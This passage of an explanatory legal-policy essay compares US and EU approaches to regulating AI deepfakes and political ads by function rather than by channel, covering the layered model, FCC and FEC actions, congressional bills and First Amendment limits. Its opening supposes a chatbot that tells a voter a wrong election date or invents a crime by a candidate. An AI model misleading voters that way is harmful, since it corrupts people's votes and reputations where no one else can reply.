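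A private lawsuit would also be difficult. Product liability mainly compensates physical injury and property damage, and a lost vote is neither. If the chatbot had invented a crime by a candidate, the candidate could sue for defamation but would have to meet the same demanding test for public figures that Talarico would face over the NRSC's ad.

Most of these obstacles would remain if a newspaper had printed the wrong date by mistake, but the newspaper's error would be easier to correct. Election officials can read the newspaper and demand a correction, which its other readers will also see. Judges Park and Mendez relied on that kind of public reply when they struck down the Hawaii and California deepfake laws. No one else can reply to a chatbot answer that only one voter has seen. The company that runs the chatbot may have a record of everyone who asked the same question and could send them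 the right date, but none of the rules in the table requires it to.

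## Proposals to regulate by function instead of by channel

Chatbots are only the latest technology to fall between the categories of US communications law. Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at MIT, anticipated the problem in his 1983 book *Technologies of Freedom*. He expected print, telephone calls and television to end up on the same electronic networks, and he asked which body of law would then apply. According to Kirkus Reviews, the First Amendment protected newspapers and books from regulation, while the government regulated telephone and postal services as common carriers. Broadcasters needed licences, which came with duties.

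Pool warned that the broadcasting tradition would spread, leaving future communications "unnecessarily regulated under the unfree tradition of law", in a passage reprinted in Brookings' *Technologies of Freedom Revisited*. He wanted to keep analogue-era rules away from electronic publishing and digital networks, according to Technology Liberation Front's *Ithiel de Sola Pool's "Technologies of Freedom" Turns 30* (2013).

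Pool's warning applies to every proposal to treat channels alike, because equal treatment can mean fewer rules for television or more rules for everything else. He wanted electronic media to have the freedom of print. The Supreme Court gave the internet roughly that freedom in *Reno* but left *Red Lion* in place for broadcasting, so his fear did not come true, but the legal split between the two media remained.

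Pool also imagined a single common carrier that would meet every media need. Mueller, in *Digital Convergence and Its Consequences*, attributes convergence largely to the falling cost of computing power, which did not require one company to own everything. A single carrier would have been fairly simple to regulate, because the government could have required it to carry everyone. A deepfake now passes through many companies before it reaches a viewer, and a legislature must choose which of them should have a legal duty.

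### The layered model

Kevin Werbach, a former FCC lawyer who had worked on new technology, argued in *A Layered Model for Internet Policy* (2002) that communications law should follow the structure of the internet, in which each layer has its own function and relies on the layer beneath it.

Werbach objected to the existing service categories because small questions of classification had large effects. Under a 1996 statute, the caller's local telephone company paid the recipient's company for completing a local call. Households then began dialling their internet providers, which did not call them, so the payments went one way. Telephone companies that served those providers built up claims worth several billion dollars, and their right to the money depended on whether a call to the internet was local. In 1999 the FCC decided that it was not, but a federal appeals court threw out the decision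 the next year. Werbach also pointed out that a telephone company had to open its high-speed internet lines to competitors, while a cable company selling much the same service did not.

He proposed four layers. Suppose someone makes a fake video in which a school board candidate admits to taking kickbacks from a bus company:

- **Physical.** This layer contains the television station's frequency, the cable company's wires and the fibre that carries internet traffic. The government can prevent interference and stop a dominant owner from shutting out rivals, whatever the video shows.
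- **Logical.** This layer directs traffic, for example through the system that matches a website's name to a numerical address. The fake gives the government no reason to change how that system works.
- **Applications.** YouTube, a streaming service and the AI tool that made the video all belong here. California's duty to mark AI-generated files would be an application rule.
- **Content.** The video itself belongs here. A law against defamation or impersonation would apply whether a viewer received it by antenna or by fibre.

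Under this model, a television station's frequency would justify rules about interference but no special rules about what the station airs, a sharp departure from *Red Lion*. Congress would have to decide whether the no-censorship rule should cover every service that sells ads to candidates or none of them.

Solum and Chung (2004), in *The Layers Principle*, turned the idea into a test for legislation. A law should respect the separation between layers and act as close as possible to the layer it is meant to affect. The further a law acts from that layer, they argued, the more lawful activity it will interfere with and the more of its target it will miss.

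One of their examples was a Pennsylvania law on child pornography that led internet providers to block numerical addresses, which many websites can share. A federal judge struck the law down in 2004 after finding that providers had blocked more than a million innocent sites while trying to block fewer than 400 illegal ones. An order to block the site hosting the school board video would carry the same risk. California's AB 2655 regulated platforms to control videos, only one layer away from its target, but it still gave platforms a reason to remove lawful satire.

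The layered model was popular for a while. The telephone company MCI drafted legislation based on it, but Congress did not adopt it. Even the Competitive Enterprise Institute's critical paper *MCI's Layered Approach* called the model "a seductive analytical tool". Computer scientists also had doubts. CITP's *Layers*, a post on a Princeton technology policy blog, praised Solum and Chung's account of layering but questioned how they linked it to the principle that a network should leave most functions to the devices at its edges. *Protocol Layering and Internet Policy* lists technologies that challenge the model, including WiFi routers, security functions inside the network and wireless broadband.

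For AI, the boundary between applications and content causes more trouble. The Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Three layers of the internet* (2024) combines the two in a single layer, which also includes content moderation and AI governance. This fits chatbots better than Werbach's version, because the same AI model is both the application a voter opens and the source of the wrong date she gets. The layered model would make it irrelevant whether the school board video came by antenna or by fibre, but it could not settle what the First Amendment allows a content rule to forbid.

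### Redefining a company by what it offers

In December 2014, the FCC proposed a smaller change to the legal category of "multichannel video programming distributors", which covers cable and satellite companies. The category would also include online services that sell several linear streams (channels that show programmes on a schedule), "regardless of the technology used" (FCC, 2014). The agency had earlier leaned towards the view that a distributor must own its transmission facilities. Tom Wheeler, the FCC's chair, wanted the definition to depend on the service offered and "not on how those services reach viewers", according to Next TV's *FCC Circulates Item Making Linear OVDs MVPDs*.

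The proposal was meant to promote competition. Wheeler explained in *Statement of Chairman Tom Wheeler* that new online services had faltered because they could not get programmes owned by cable networks and broadcasters. The new status would have let them complain to the FCC about such refusals. They would also have taken on duties including closed captioning, equal employment rules and good-faith negotiation with stations, according to Kelley Drye's *FCC to Redefine What it Means to be an "MVPD"*. The change would probably not have extended the no-censorship rule to them, because Section 315 applies to stations and cable systems, not to the wider category.

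The proposal would have replaced one distinction with another. An online package of live channels would have joined the category, but Netflix, which lets viewers choose when to watch, would not. The film studios' trade association, the MPAA (2015), noted that the FCC had sorted online video into five types, and argued that the market was already thriving, with 5.7 billion films and 56.9 billion television programmes viewed online in 2013.

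The FCC collected comments but never adopted the rule. Part of the difficulty was the statute, which defines these distributors by the "channels" they sell and defines a channel as part of the frequency spectrum used in a cable system. The FCC would have had to persuade a court that an internet stream also counts. Copyright was a second obstacle, which Covington's *Inside FCC Proposal to Regulate Online Video Distributors* (2015) raised early on. The FCC could help a service negotiate for a channel, but it could not give the service the copyright licence that cable systems have for the channel's programmes. Some online companies, including Amazon, did not want the status.

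Others would group companies by how they shape what people read and watch. Abiri (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Media*, groups chatbots with search engines and social networks because all three use algorithms and large amounts of data to control the flow of information, and a few companies dominate them. He thinks laws such as the EU's AI Act focus too much on measurable risks and neglect whether the public can trust these companies. His proposals include changing liability shields such as Section 230, strengthening competition, and creating a legal duty to act in users' interests.

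Abiri's category would help the voter in Phoenix more than the FCC's would, because it covers the company that answered her question. But it leaves out television stations, so a fake video would still face different rules on YouTube and on the local news. It also combines search engines and chatbots, which Section 230 may treat differently.

### The FEC's position on fraud

Election law offers a more direct way to write one rule for every channel. In July 2023 the advocacy group Public Citizen asked the FEC to confirm in a regulation that the federal ban on fraudulent misrepresentation covers deliberately deceptive AI content. Its examples included a deepfake that made Paul Vallas, a candidate for mayor of Chicago, appear indifferent to police killings, according to The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns* (2024).

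The FEC received more than 2,000 comments and declined to write a regulation. On September 19, 2024, it voted 5–1, with Ellen Weintraub opposed, for an interpretive rule, a statement of how it reads existing law (Bloomberg Law, *AI-Created Political Ad Use Limited by Decades-Old Law, FEC Says*, 2024). The rule, *Fraudulent Misrepresentation of Campaign Authority* (2024), confirms that the ban on falsely claiming to act for a candidate or party applies when AI is used. It does not bind the public or the FEC, which will apply the law case by case.

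In *Statement on Interpretive Rule Regarding 52 USC 30124*, Democratic commissioners Lindenbaum and Broussard called the decision important and bipartisan. R Street, a think tank that favours limited government, liked its focus on prohibited activities instead of tools. In *FEC's Spineless 'Compromise' Proposal Leaves U.S. Elections Vulnerable*, Robert Weissman of Public Citizen accused the FEC of preparing to "punt".

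R Street is right that the ban does not depend on technology, but the ban is still narrow. It does not cover the Vallas video because the FEC regulates only federal races. *State and Regulatory Agency Approaches to Limiting Deepfakes in Political Advertising*, a 2025 note in a Vanderbilt law journal, gives the example of an AI-generated image of Donald Trump embracing Anthony Fauci, which Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign shared in June 2023. The ban probably did not apply because DeSantis's campaign did not pretend to be Trump's. Ken Paxton could use the same defence for his ad with a fake James Talarico if he gives his spoken approval. Most attack ads attribute words to an opponent while openly coming from someone else.

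The FEC may soon be able to enforce this ban again. On December 1, 2026, a Senate committee advanced the nominations of Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson on a party-line vote (Greenwood, *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*, 2026), and the full Senate expected to vote on December 7 (Greenwood, *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*, 2026). Confirming both would restore the FEC's quorum of four, but it could act only if every member agreed. Dozens of the complaints that built up while the FEC lacked a quorum will probably be dismissed, according to the New York Times report in Political Wire. The ban stayed in force throughout, and the Justice Department could still bring criminal cases (Garrett, Congressional Research Service, 2025).

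### Two bills in Congress

The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act would cover the attack ads that the fraud ban misses. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Josh Hawley, Chris Coons and Susan Collins introduced it in September 2023. It would forbid anyone to knowingly distribute deceptive AI-generated images, audio or video of a federal candidate to influence an election or raise money. It has exceptions for satire and for news coverage that warns the audience. The candidate could sue for damages and ask a judge to stop the distribution.

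The ban would apply on every channel, but the channel would still matter as evidence. The definition depends on what a reasonable person would believe after considering the video's quality and the nature of the channel that carried it. A clip that nobody would take seriously on a comedy account might deceive people if it aired during a commercial break in the news. Treating the channel as evidence is more sensible than listing media, as the FEC's definitions do, though a satirist would have trouble predicting how a clip would be judged once other people had copied it elsewhere.

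Klobuchar and Lisa Murkowski, a Republican from Alaska, introduced the AI Transparency in Elections Act in March 2024. Their bill would require a disclaimer on political ads whose images, audio or video are substantially AI-generated, such as a campaign ad showing a cheering crowd invented with AI. It would not cover small changes such as cropping and colour editing, or an unpaid joke that a volunteer makes about a senator.

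The Senate Rules Committee approved both bills in May 2024. In July Senator Bill Hagerty, a Republican, blocked Klobuchar's attempt to pass them without a recorded vote, and they lapsed when that Congress ended. The sponsors of the ban reintroduced it in March 2025. Neither proposal had become law by the November 2026 elections, and any version still pending will lapse on January 3, 2027.

A federal law would avoid two problems that defeated or complicated state laws, Section 230 and the no-censorship rule, because Congress wrote both and can make exceptions to them. Congress cannot make an exception to the First Amendment, however, and an opponent of the Protect Elections Act could argue that Klobuchar's own disclaimer bill is a less restrictive alternative to a ban.

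### The EU's regulation on political advertising

The European Union has gone furthest in regulating political content regardless of channel. Its regulation on the transparency and targeting of political advertising has applied in full since October 10, 2025. It covers messages spread "by any means", usually for payment or as part of an organised campaign, if they come from a political actor or are designed to influence an election, a vote or lawmaking. It does not cover unpaid personal opinions.

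In the EU, a political ad in print, on television or online must carry a label that identifies it as political and names the sponsor. It must also direct people to a notice with details such as how much the sponsor spent. Sponsors, the firms that help them and publishers all have duties, and fines can reach 6% of annual turnover. In the three months before a vote, firms may not sell political advertising services to most sponsors from outside the EU.

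The regulation's strict limits on using personal data to choose an audience still depend on the channel. They apply only online, because a newspaper cannot show a different page to each reader. The regulation also leaves AI-generated images to Article 50 of the AI Act. If a party in Belgium paid for a deepfake ad, the regulation would require telling viewers who paid for it, and the AI Act would require telling them that the video was fake.

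The regulation's largest effect so far has been on the supply of advertising. Google and Meta stopped selling political ads in the EU before it fully applied. Google objected that the definition was too broad for the company to reliably identify every ad covered, and Meta complained of unworkable requirements and legal uncertainty. Both companies had an interest in making the law look impractical, but their withdrawal meant that a charity campaigning on a housing bill or a small party trying to reach voters in one town could no longer buy ads on Facebook or YouTube. Unpaid posts continued, and the regulation does not require a label on an ordinary user's deepfake.

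In 2018, Maryland required large websites to publish details of the political ads they carried, and Google stopped accepting such ads for the state's elections. Newspapers sued, and in *Washington Post v. McManus* (2019) a federal appeals court ruled that Maryland could not apply the law to them. The court stressed that the state had put the burden on the sites that carried the ads instead of on the political groups that bought them. American legislators who want to copy the EU's duties for publishers would have to deal with that ruling.

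The table compares the proposals.

| Proposal | Who is covered | What triggers a duty | Main legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layered model | Network owners, services and speakers, under separate rules | Activity at a particular layer | Congress would have to rewrite the Communications Act |
| FCC's 2014 proposal | Online services that sell live channels | Selling several scheduled streams | The statute's definition of a channel |
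| Abiri's digital media platforms | Search engines, social networks and generative AI companies | Controlling information with algorithms | Protection for editorial choices under *Moody* |
| FEC's 2024 position | Federal candidates and their agents; anyone raising money | Falsely claiming to act for a candidate or party | The interpretation does not bind anyone |
| Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act | Anyone who knowingly distributes the fake | Deceptive AI media of a federal candidate, used to influence an election or raise money | Strict scrutiny |
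| AI Transparency in Elections Act | Sponsors of political ads | Substantially AI-generated images, audio or video | Compelled speech |
| EU regulation | Sponsors, advertising firms and publishers | A political ad on any channel | Disputes over what counts as political |

### Whether a function-based rule is still content-based

A law that applies to political deepfakes on every channel still depends on what the speech shows. The Vanderbilt note tries to avoid this by arguing that bans on deepfakes regulate the manner of speech, as a town's limits on sign size do, and that courts should therefore apply intermediate scrutiny. Critics could still accuse a candidate of anything, as long as they did not use a realistic fake to do it.

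The argument has some support in *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022). The Supreme Court held that a billboard rule was not content-based merely because an official had to read the billboard to apply it. But the Austin rule depended only on whether a sign advertised something on the same site, and it singled out no topic. Most deepfake election laws single out candidates, and the judges in the California, Hawaii and Montana cases treated such laws as content-based.

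A legislature could define the regulated function without reference to politics. For example, a law against using a cloned voice to commit fraud would apply whether the voice imitated a banker or a senator, and the First Amendment does not protect fraud. Such a law would work well against scams but would not cover the NRSC's ad, which was not used to take anyone's money.

Rules requiring ads to disclose who paid for them are also easier to defend in court. In *Citizens United* the Supreme Court upheld such disclosure under "exacting scrutiny", which requires a substantial relation between the disclosure and an important government interest and is easier to pass than strict scrutiny. Rules based on payment can therefore cover every channel with less legal risk than rules based on what a video depicts. Klobuchar and Murkowski's disclaimer is somewhere between the two, because it applies to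 paid political ads but tells viewers how the sponsor made them. Judge Mendez's view that states must meet strict scrutiny to require labels on noncommercial speech would be a serious obstacle to the disclaimer.

### Whether functions are easier to define than channels

Critics can fairly point out that functions are hard to define precisely. Google could not tell which ads were political under the EU's definition, and the FCC had to divide online video into five types. In 1998, to decide which internet calls resembled ordinary phone service, the agency had to sort them into three kinds based on whether each end used a telephone or a computer.

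Channels used to be easier to define than functions, since a station needs a transmitter and a cable company needs wires. That is no longer true in the cases that matter most for AI. For example, it is unclear whether a paid ad on Netflix is a "public communication" under the FEC's 2022 rule. Businesses also respond to channel definitions by moving to other channels. Werbach warned that if rules for identical services depended on the underlying technology, companies would design services to suit the rules rather than their customers.

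Some functions are much clearer than others. Buying an ad leaves a contract and an invoice, and offering an image generator to the public is just as easy to observe. Influencing "the public debate" would be too vague to work as a legal test, and the EU made its rule vaguer by including messages about legislation. Congress could use the narrower categories already in campaign law, such as ads that mention a candidate shortly before an election, and accept that some issue ads would not be covered.

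### Whether the differences between channels still matter

Channels also differ in ways a uniform rule may ignore. A television station can review each political ad before it airs, but a large social network cannot review every post in advance. A correction can appear directly under a post but not under a television ad. Bollinger defended unequal treatment for a different reason, arguing that an unregulated medium can check the regulated one. Werbach accepted that equal rules are not always the right goal, because a company's position can justify different duties.

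The Supreme Court has upheld at least one distinction between media. In *McConnell v. FEC* (2003), opponents of the "electioneering communication" rules objected that the rules covered television and radio but not print or the internet. The Court answered that Congress had found many televised ads paid for with unregulated money and could address those first. That reasoning was sound for 2002 but is much weaker now that so much political advertising runs on streaming services, although a court would probably still let Congress proceed in steps.

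Most of these differences concern the companies that carry content, so a rule that puts the duty on the sponsor avoids many of them. The sponsor knows how it made the ad, whether the ad runs on a station in Dallas or on YouTube. The form of the notice can still vary, since a radio listener needs to hear it and a reader needs to see it.

Congress could also replace the list of channels in the definition of an electioneering communication with a test of payment and audience size. If it kept the present threshold of 50,000 potential recipients and covered any paid placement, the rule would apply to a streaming campaign across Texas but not to a leaflet for one neighbourhood. It would not apply to Musk's unpaid repost of the Harris parody, however many people watched it. To include the repost, Congress would have to regulate unpaid speech, and the rule would then cover Facebook users such as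 Dawn O'Brien, who challenged Hawaii's law, unless lawmakers set an audience threshold for ordinary users. With such a threshold, a person could break the law because strangers shared her post, since nobody can know in advance how far a post will spread.
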